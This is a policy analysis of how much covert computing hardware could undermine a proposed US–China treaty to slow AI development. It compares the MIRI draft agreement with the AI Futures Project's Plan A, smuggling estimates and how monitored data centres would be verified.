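# How much hidden AI computing would defeat a treaty to slow AI development

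## What would the treaty limit, and what would count as defeating it?

A treaty to slow artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between states to limit how capable AI systems become and how soon, and it would have to include the United States and China. Most of the detailed proposals rely on regulating hardware. Developers train the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies design and manufacture those chips, and the largest data centres that house them can use as much electricity as a whole power plant produces. Inspectors could therefore count the chips and monitor how they are used. However, a state or a company might hide some chips, or secretly use inspected chips for forbidden work. How much cheating a treaty could withstand depends on what it forbids and what counts as defeating it.

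### Chips, operations and training

"Compute" can mean either the processing that AI chips do or the stock of chips able to do it. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Because chips differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) with the same processing power.

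AI developers use compute for three kinds of work: pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Pretraining is the first stage, and a large one, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the better ones. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, whether for a paying customer or for a laboratory that wants thousands of AI programmers. RL and inference overlap, because the attempts a model makes during RL are themselves inference. A data centre doing RL may therefore look, for much of the day, like one serving customers.

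Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without repeating the pretraining.

Developers can build better models by using more compute or through algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same capability with less compute. If such methods halved the compute needed each year, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would do what took 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. A fixed limit on FLOP therefore allows more capable models over time, unless someone also slows the research into these methods.

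An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The table is based on this daily figure.

| H100s running together | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
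| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times depend on the assumptions. An H100 works roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here, and a well-run cluster might reach 50% utilisation. With both changes, 16 chips would perform 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years.

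Declared compute is the chips whose location inspectors know and whose use they monitor. Undeclared chips are those a party keeps outside the monitoring system. Hidden compute is the undeclared chips plus any declared compute secretly used for forbidden work. A covert project is an organised effort to develop forbidden AI with hidden compute. Leakage is the share of legal AI progress (methods, data, weights) that a covert project can obtain and use.

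### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty of this kind exists, and as of early December 2026 the United States and China are not publicly negotiating one. Their agreements so far are much narrower, such as the one they reached in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Earlier that year, a Chinese delegation in Switzerland dismissed American worries about runaway AI and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

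Talks revived in 2026. In September the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new dialogue on "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) should also include an exchange of practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he announced a further understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

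None of this counts chips or limits training runs. On 19 November, President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Anews, *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He and President Xi Jinping met the same day, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved, and are expected to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI and recommends an international standards body instead (Trager, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, "How to slow the AI race", 2026, the Greek version of his *Foreign Affairs* essay).

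Companies have gone further than governments, at least on paper. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with the first threshold tied to whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The same day Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, called for US law to control the pace of development. He also delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, but acknowledged in his essay that smaller-scale research inside the company continues in the meantime (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A treaty that stopped only large training runs would also allow such research to continue. Neither company's proposal would bind a foreign state.

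### The MIRI draft agreement

The two most detailed treaty proposals therefore come from outside government. The stricter one is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The treaty aims to delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

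The draft sorts new training runs by size, using example thresholds that the parties could change. Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP requires approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Existing models stay in use, so for years the most capable legal models would be roughly as capable as the best models at signing.

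To verify compliance with these limits, the coalition would trace existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to hold more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inside the facilities, the inspectors' first job would be to distinguish running existing models from training new ones. They would do this in person until engineers have built tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips.

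The first row of the table shows how the chip limit supports the FLOP limits. The largest cluster that escapes monitoring would cross the 10^22 FLOP limit in 18 days, which leaves room for some unapproved training, but it would need five years to cross 10^24. That is a long time to keep one training run going on ageing hardware, though the treaty is meant to last for decades. Crossing the limit sooner would require more chips in one place or several small clusters working together.

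Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts chips and also research that would push AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence gathering to help. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized legal runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Detection would not stop a country that openly violates the treaty, so the draft provides for sanctions and, at the most extreme, disrupting that country's project.

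They think the scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that progress in AI would weaken it and that the political will is missing. They also think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next contender would probably need a couple of years. Both figures are judgements about the time needed to reach the current frontier, and exclude any further time needed to reach superintelligence.

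### Plan A and Plan S

The other proposal, *AI 2040*, is written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. It describes, year by year, what would happen if governments adopted the group's recommended policy, "Plan A". In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends the policy but does not claim that events will go this way.

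Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the fullest short account of the terms. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, but in this piece he speaks for himself. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors may inspect. The planners estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that the other side would hide the remaining 1.5% and use it for the most dangerous project it could manage.

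Under Plan A, legal development continues inside the audited data centres, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The legal stock of chips grows throughout. Plan A therefore has no fixed limit like MIRI's 10^24, and what it forbids changes between 2031 and 2036.

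Plan A also has limited time, for three reasons. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse. Better chips and methods may eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university department's equipment, which no inspector could keep up with. And a covert project would keep working on its hidden chips while the treaty was in force. Alexander reports the planners' calculation that a project with 1.5% of the chips would take somewhat over a decade to produce a runaway advance. That figure comes from a model that relies on many judgements, so it is harder to defend than the general claim that the treaty must finish its work before a covert project succeeds.

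The two proposals disagree most about research. MIRI would restrict it, while Plan A would require developers to publish all of it so that outsiders can check their safety claims and no country fears a secret lead. Publication would also give a covert project every legal method, so nearly all ideas would leak. Plan A would therefore hold back algorithmic progress and let legal AI improve mainly through more chips, because a covert project can copy a published idea far more easily than it can build a giant data centre.

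In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that if researchers may go on talking freely, they will probably find a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would achieve little. This critic would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance, and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant objected that both governments would then learn the efficient method, and that governments are better placed than anyone else to run it in secret. The dispute depends on how much algorithmic progress works without large amounts of compute. A third participant suggested that about 90% of it requires scale, but gave no derivation, and a single method that doesn't require scale might be enough to prove the first critic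 right.

Plan A also accepts a danger that its planners call "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side stays able to destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks out of the treaty. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that a delay of days in responding could be fatal, since a defector might have troops ready to defend its data centres and might have disabled any shutdown mechanism in the chips. This danger comes from declared compute seized in the open, so it grows with the legal stock of chips, however few are hidden.

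*AI 2040* also sketches harsher and milder alternatives. The harsh one, Plan S, is a long halt, which its supporters hope would gain more than 25 years. The AI Futures Project side of the discussion called it a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A contributor to the project from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, favoured either Plan S or a variant of Plan A that restricts the supply of chips and lets research continue at the slower pace that results. He guessed that in many circumstances the variant alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

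### Four meanings of defeat

Forty unregistered H100s in a warehouse would violate the MIRI agreement but not necessarily defeat it. The amount of hidden computing needed to defeat it varies by several orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as defeat.

If defeating the treaty means breaking any of its rules, it takes almost no hidden computing. Under the MIRI draft, adding a seventeenth H100 to an unmonitored room that already holds sixteen is a violation, and the extra chip costs about $30,000 at the 2025 price. Breaking the draft's central prohibition would take about 80 H100s, worth $2.5 million, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year. No inspectorate could promise to catch every violation of that size. The resulting model would probably be weak, though, since Scher and colleagues say that frontier development takes thousands of chips. This definition of defeat is of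 little use under Plan A, because its planners assume that both sides will break the rules from the first day.

A more serious standard is that the covert project reaches a capability the treaty was meant to delay. The compute required then depends on the capability, the methods and the time available. If a model with that capability needs 10^26 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration, training it within a year would take about 8,000 H100s. Methods ten times as efficient would reduce the number to 800, and spreading that training over five years would reduce it to 160. Stolen weights might remove most of the pretraining and leave RL as the main use of compute. But a project usually needs more compute than one successful run uses, because developers also use compute on experiments and failed runs. The number of hidden chips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the project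 started with and how long it has had.

The covert project might instead have to overtake the legal frontier. This is the meaning that matters to a government afraid of a rival's military advantage. Roughly, it happens when

hidden compute × efficiency of the covert project's methods > compute behind the best legal model × efficiency of the legal methods.

If leakage is complete, both sides are equally efficient and only their compute matters. If a cheat holds 1.5% of the chips and legal projects hold the rest, the legal side has 66 times as much compute. That ratio makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because many companies share the legal chips and use some of them to serve customers. If the largest legal project had a tenth of the declared stock, it would have less than seven times the cheat's compute. A capability ceiling could shrink that advantage further by preventing the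 project from using all its chips.

The proposals differ on this measure. The MIRI draft and Plan S would hold the legal frontier fixed. If the best model at signing had taken 10^26 FLOP, a covert project could match it at any time by running 8,000 H100s for a year, or fewer as methods improved. Plan A would let the frontier advance, and once legal runs had grown a hundredfold, the same project would need 800,000. A cache of chips that threatens the balance of power under a halt might therefore be only a nuisance under Plan A, but this protection depends on allowing far more capable legal AI. Reaching a forbidden capability is also different from overtaking the legal frontier. A covert system that matches the best human experts would be alarming in 2031, but it would be ordinary in 2036 if the ceiling had risen that far by then.

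Finally, the parties may quit because they suspect one another, even if nobody has hidden any compute. Alexander cites as precedents the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine and which expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. Neither ended because somebody found a secret arsenal. Suspicion grows with the range of things a worried government cannot rule out, and for AI chips that range is already wide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. An American official who took the upper figure seriously could suspect a hoard of more than a million H100e that does not exist, and the Chinese government would have no easy way to prove its absence. Plan A's assumption of cheating may help, since a government that signed believing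 its rival had hidden 1.5% of its chips has no new reason to leave if it finds 0.5%. It is much less certain that a president would reason so calmly after the discovery.

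## How much computing could a state or a firm hide, and on what assumptions?

Published estimates of the chips that could escape a treaty run from 10,000 to about 3 million H100e. No such treaty exists yet, so nobody has measured the real number. Researchers assumed different kinds of cheating, counted different things and started from world chip stocks of very different sizes. Adjusting for these differences removes much of the spread.

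### The estimates side by side

The most developed estimate comes from Plan A, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published with a supplement on covert projects. The figures here come from online posts and comments about the supplement by the project and its readers. The project's main estimate is that a competent Chinese diversion that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the project leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the share would be higher.

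A member of the MIRI team behind the draft agreement says nobody knows how much computing would evade it, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025 (90% interval, median 660,000). Smuggling chips past American export controls isn't the same as hiding them under a treaty, but this is the only one of the three estimates based on recorded cases.

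The table puts everything in the same units using two figures for the world's stock of AI computing. For the Plan A scenario, it uses the scenario's figure of about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. For the other rows, it uses about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, which follows from Epoch AI's remark that its median is roughly 3% of the world total.

| Estimate | Share of world stock | H100e | What it counts | Main assumptions |
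|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A supplement, 80% interval | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million | One Chinese project's chips when the deal starts | A year of competent preparation, competent American execution, no unambiguous evidence |
| Plan A median, as a share | 0.5% | 1 million | The same | The same |
| Plan A median, as a number of chips | 0.75% | 1.5 million | One secret project's chips | No allowance for detection |
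| Plan A scenario, branch with a covert project | 0.25% | 500,000 | One secret project's chips | Chosen for a story |
| Plan A as Alexander describes it | 1.5% | 3 million | All existing chips that the parties fail to locate | The other side puts every one into a single project |
| MIRI author's guess | 0.05% to 2.3% | 10,000 to 500,000 | All chips that inspectors miss, whoever holds them | Governments want the treaty to work and track nearly all new chips |
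| Epoch AI, 90% interval | 1.3% to 7% | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | No treaty and no inspectors in China |

### Reconciling the Plan A figures

If the world stock is 200 million H100e, 0.5% of it is 1 million, not 1.5 million. The date may explain the difference. AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for an earlier scenario, projects that the world stock grows 2.25-fold a year. At that rate, 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 would become 300 million by mid-year, 0.5% of which is 1.5 million.

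When a reader raised the 1.5 million figure, one of the planners gave a different explanation, saying that it does not yet account for detection. The reader was unconvinced, with some reason, because the supplement's interval already refers to diversion without unambiguous evidence. Both statements can be true if the interval covers only what the United States knows at the start, because a project could gather its chips unnoticed and still be caught after running them for some years.

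The scenario's 500,000 is lower than either median but well inside the interval. Alexander's 1.5% is just above the top of the interval, so it is pessimistic as a forecast but sensible for planning. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a planner comments that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If that means 30 times less than any one of them, a cache of 500,000 H100e implies a laboratory with 15 million, and a cache of 1.5 million implies one with 45 million. In the scenario, only about half of the 200 million chips go to AI research, so 45 million in one company looks too high.

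For a deal in 2029, the planners' figures support a central range of 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e, with outer limits of 200,000 and 3 million, but nothing more precise. One planner has written that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

All of these are also estimates of what a competent effort could obtain, not predictions of what China will have hidden. Another planner thinks there may be a low chance that either side would attempt a significant covert project, so the expected number of hidden chips is smaller than the median suggests.

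### What the smuggling study measured

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimated the resulting smuggling in two ways, from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and from the chips on sale in China.

For the first, the researchers listed the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out diversions known to have failed. The list adds up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of it. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed it on to China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves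 50,000 processors, or about 111,000 H100e, unaccounted for. No court has ruled on most of these allegations, and the missing chips may not be in China.

Epoch AI therefore discounted the list for false or overstated claims. It then scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected. It based that rate on studies of other crimes, which suggest that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. The median estimate was 530,000 H100e. The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input does. Lowering it from 80% to 10%, the ends of the range that the researchers considered, multiplies the estimate by eight.

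The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for the months in 2025 when the United States also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It then added about a fifth for chips that never pass through a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 chips.

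The two medians are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not independent. Both depend on press reports, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. The resale method also follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the same CNAS figure to reach 452,000 H100e through 2025. These estimates agree partly because some are based on others. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes only that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine the export controls significantly, which seems a safe conclusion.

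Official paperwork shows very little of this trade. Using Chinese government records and other data, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts.

### Why smuggling is an imperfect guide

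Smugglers hid these chips from American customs officers, not from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal within China, dealers look for customers openly, and many buyers are presumably ordinary companies. If Beijing signed a treaty in good faith, it could order owners to register their chips, and much of the 660,000 would become declared compute. The rest would be scattered, judging by one dealer's description of typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. A covert project would have to collect those chips from their owners without anyone revealing the project.

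A hidden stock could also be larger than this figure, because a government could set aside chips it had imported legally or made at home, which a smuggling estimate does not include. The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The amount smuggled depends on incentives, too. It grew in 2025 partly because the export rules became stricter, and no one can predict how it would change under a treaty in which the penalty for a hidden data centre might be an air strike.

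The cases show that a single network can probably divert about 100,000 H100e while a determined government is trying to prevent it. They also show that inspectors would arrive in China without a reliable initial count.

### How many chips China has to hide

Epoch AI says that the alleged diversions total nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about a quarter of the computing China had imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal stock of roughly 1.2 million H100e, including about 220,000 from H20s. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings China's total to 1.9 million H100e, or 8% to 9% of the world total at the end of 2025.

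Other sources give both higher and lower shares. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the AI Futures Project assumes that China's share of world AI compute will rise from 11% in 2026 to nearly 16% by the end of the decade, while the United States' share falls from 87% to 84%. A United Nations report cited in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* gives China 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 75% for the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which would leave China with about 5% of the world total. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, since a list of the largest machines leaves out smaller ones.

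These shares determine what fraction of its own chips a country would have to divert to a covert project. Hiding 0.5% of world compute would take one in ten of China's chips if China has 5% of the total, and one in thirty if it has 15%. Hiding Alexander's 1.5% would take nearly a third of China's chips at the 5% share, and Chinese industry would find that hard to overlook. For the United States, 0.5% of the world total is less than one chip in 170.

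Published figures for China's share differ by about ten percentage points, while the hidden share in dispute is around one percentage point. The estimates would have to become much more precise before anyone could verify a treaty.

### Preparation, records and factories

A year of preparation is more valuable than it sounds when the stock is growing this fast. If it grows 2.25-fold a year, 56% of the chips that exist on the day of signing are less than a year old. Suppose that China has 15% of the 200 million chips in the Plan A scenario, or 30 million. It would then have acquired about 17 million of them in the previous twelve months, and could set aside a million by diverting 6% of that year's deliveries. (Thirty million is about 16 times what China had at the end of 2025, so the example depends on the forecast growth arriving.)

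A second year of warning would raise the proportion of new chips only from 56% to 80%, so longer preparation adds little to the number of chips a cheat can obtain. It probably does more to improve the concealment, because builders can finish a site and managers can move staff before foreign intelligence services have a particular reason to watch. A government surprised by a deal would have to take chips out of working data centres, whose operators would know what had been removed.

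A state can hide computing in ways a private firm can't, because it controls the police and the records. Its officials can tell the customs service, the tax office and the electricity company to give the same false account, and can put a data centre inside a military base. But they can't rewrite records held abroad. The gap at Megaspeed came to light because somebody could compare imports with the machines that Nvidia found installed. A state might avoid leaving this kind of trail by making its own chips instead of buying them from a foreign supplier.

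Domestic factories matter most after signing, when they determine whether a hidden stock can grow. Verification under the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on tracking chips, and MIRI is optimistic about tracking new ones because so few companies make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90% of the advanced processors, one Dutch company makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them, and two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could put cameras in these plants, count components at each stage and watch the destruction of defective parts. The MIRI author expects these measures to cover effectively all new chips, but acknowledges that China is developing its own supply chain.

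A factory could hide working chips by reporting them as defective. Suppose that it makes a million H100e of working chips a year, and that 60% of its chips work but it reports 55%. It could then hide one working chip in twelve, or about 83,000 H100e a year. If 10% of the hidden chips failed each year, the hidden stock would eventually level off at about 830,000 H100e. Underreporting at one modest factory could therefore eventually leave as many chips hidden as failing to find a large stockpile when the treaty began.

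One critic of Plan A, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, would remove the problem by having the United States, its allies and China destroy a large part of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the equipment those factories use. The critic expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, and trusts governments far more to control physical objects than to regulate research. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. The destruction would make any chips hidden beforehand irreplaceable, but also more valuable to whoever had them.

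Consumer chips are a smaller loophole. The AI Futures Project counts only AI-relevant compute, so its figure of 200 million excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. The MIRI author's guess allows for somebody buying and modifying such cards, but he considers this method very susceptible to detection. If, for illustration, a card did a tenth of the work of an H100, matching 100,000 H100e would take a million cards, which would be awkward to link together for a large training run. A state has easier ways to get chips, but a small group that needs the equivalent of a thousand H100s may find ten thousand gaming cards the most practical option.

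### Chips that fail

Hidden chips wear out, and a project without a factory or a smuggling route cannot replace them. Neither side has good data on how quickly chips fail. The MIRI author says he knows of no good estimates. The critic who favors dismantling the industry believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and wonders whether the planners took this into account. If "most" means four in five and the failure rate is constant, about 28% of the remaining chips fail each year.

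The table starts with a stock of 500,000 H100e and compares that failure rate with lower ones. A chip-year is the computing one H100 does in a year of running. Without failures, the stock would deliver 5 million chip-years in ten years.

| Failing each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Chip-years of work in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 390,000 | 300,000 | 4.0 million |
| 10% | 300,000 | 170,000 | 3.3 million |
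| 20% | 160,000 | 54,000 | 2.2 million |
| 28% | 97,000 | 19,000 | 1.7 million |

Chip failures reduce the number of working chips left at the end of a project much more than they reduce the total work done. Under the harshest assumption, the project finishes with 4% of its chips but has done a third of the work it would have done if no chips had failed. Failures therefore do much more harm to a project that plans to prepare quietly for ten years and then run an enormous number of AI workers than to one that does its heavy training early.

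Managers could also store part of the hidden stock unpowered and salvage working parts from broken servers. If chips wear out mainly through use, storage would mean less computing at first and more later, with about the same total. Hardware failure therefore limits how long a hidden stock is useful, but treaty planners cannot count on it to end the threat within five years.

### Four kinds of cheater

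Only a major state could plausibly hide hundreds of thousands or millions of chips. It has that many, and it controls the officials who would otherwise report them. The Plan A researchers studied China most closely and think an American project could divert a similar amount. The United States would need to divert a far smaller fraction of its chips than China would, but most of them belong to companies that have shareholders and foreign employees and that the press writes about constantly. China could keep people quiet more easily.

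A firm acting against its own government is in a much weaker position. The police, the tax authorities and the electricity supplier could all be looking for it, and any employee can report it. It can understate how many chips it owned before signing, but the manufacturer has the sales records. Apart from the two largest, the cases that Epoch AI collected each involve between a handful of chips and about 10,000. In one, a broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was large enough to require Nvidia staff to visit and see the equipment installed. Epoch AI's list leaves out diversions known to have failed, so the visit evidently did not prevent this one. Thousands of chips, or perhaps the low tens of thousands, seems a fair estimate of what a firm might hide alone. A large AI company would be more tempted to misuse its monitored chips, since it already has plenty.

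State help changes this considerably. *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, by Buckley and Barnes, reports that China's Ministry of State Security has run a campaign for at least two years to obtain advanced chips and intelligence about them. A team reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin, and part of its job is to help Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them in. The sources are anonymous current and former officials of governments outside China, and they give no quantities. China has called the related claim that it spied on the head of Nvidia a fabrication.

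Under a treaty, a favoured company with this sort of backing would have less to fear from its own police and could use the service's contacts abroad. The alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed networks, at 100,000 H100e or a little more each, give some idea of the scale. A government could raise that towards its own limit by adding chips from other companies, but each extra company might reveal the scheme. The government could also blame the company. Inspectors who found 50,000 chips in a private warehouse would have to decide whether a criminal or the state was responsible, and the sanctions might depend on their answer.

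Groups outside the treaty vary most. In an online exchange about the MIRI agreement, one critic asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from buying up surplus chips, recruiting disaffected researchers and building superintelligence. A member of the MIRI team replied that there would be little surplus, because the agreement lets monitored chips keep running existing models, and that the expertise is scarce. Money also limits such groups. An H100e costs about $18,000 at the value per chip in the Supermicro case, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. A billion dollars would therefore buy roughly 28,000 to 38,000 H100e on the black market, before any spending on buildings, power or staff.

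A country that refuses to sign has no duty to declare anything, so its problem is getting chips. The AI Futures Project assumes that in 2026 all countries outside the United States and China together hold about 2% of AI compute. That share of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 440,000 H100e, divided among many countries. A rich non-signatory could easily afford 100,000 chips, but it would struggle to buy them once the United States and China were policing the factories, and it could hardly deny the purchase afterwards.

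### Shares and absolute numbers

Plan A's estimates are mostly percentages and MIRI's is a number of chips, so the comparison between them changes as the world stock grows. The last row of this table is hypothetical and assumes ten times the stock in the row above.

| World stock of AI chips | 0.5% of the stock | 500,000 H100e as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 110,000 | 2.3% |
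| 100 million (AI Futures Project's forecast for December 2027) | 500,000 | 0.5% |
| 200 million (Plan A scenario, start of 2029) | 1 million | 0.25% |
| 2 billion | 10 million | 0.025% |

Plan A and the MIRI paper roughly agree on what proportion of chips would stay hidden. Plan A's absolute numbers are much higher mostly because it assumes a later deal, when there would be more chips. Its range of 0.1% to 1.4%, applied to the stock at the end of 2025, gives 22,000 to 310,000 H100e, which is entirely within the MIRI paper's range. If the proportion stays about the same, each year of delay at the forecast rate of growth more than doubles the number of chips that a cheat can hide, which is a good argument for signing either treaty early.

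Under Plan A the legal stock keeps growing after the treaty takes effect, so a cache of 500,000 would fall from 0.25% of the world total to 0.025% if that total reached 2 billion. The covert project would then be further behind legal developers, but its cache would be the same size and could still train whatever it could train before.

As the number of legal chips grows, misusing monitored chips also becomes more attractive relative to hiding separate ones. A hidden warehouse of 500,000 chips would equal one in 400 legal chips if there were 200 million of them, and one in 4,000 if there were 2 billion. If inspectors could verify 99.9% of the work done on 2 billion monitored chips, the unverified work could still occupy 2 million chips, four times as many as in the warehouse.

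## How accurately must monitored data centres be accounted for?

Declared compute is the second source of hidden compute. Under Plan A it is by far the larger stock, so small accounting errors matter. If the parties declare 200 million H100e and inspectors can account for 99% of the work those chips do, the missing 1% is equivalent to 2 million H100e, four times a hidden stock of 500,000. Inspectors would have to account for 99.75% of the work to reduce the gap to 500,000 H100e.

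But no single government controls all 200 million chips. If China has 15% of them and the United States 84%, a 1% error leaves 300,000 H100e unexplained in China and about 1.7 million in the United States. To rule out a hidden project of the same size, Chinese inspectors in American data centres would need measurements more than five times as precise as those of American inspectors in Chinese ones.

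An unexplained 1% of monitored computing would also be less useful to a cheating government than a secret warehouse. It would consist of spare hours on chips in many guarded buildings, whereas 500,000 chips at one site could work together on a large model. Random measurement errors partly cancel when sites are added together. If inspectors measured 1,000 equal sites to within about 1% each, their total would be off by only about 0.03%. But they could not rely on this against a cheating government, because its errors would not be random.

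### What inspectors have to show

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the American think tank RAND, divides the inspectors' job into four tasks. Inspectors must show that declared chips did the work their owners reported, that the rules allowed this work, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no secret data centres exist.

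The first and third tasks are easy to confuse. A company might prove that every customer conversation it declared was real and still have had a tenth of its chips free for something else. A cheat would presumably choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice, so the scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Small violations of different kinds could also add up, so Baker and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for each task.

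Baker and colleagues think states could build six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each complete layer would cover all four tasks. The three that rely on people could start soonest, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. The technical layers could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could probably get around them until engineers solve a long list of open problems. The study covers only large-scale use, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months.

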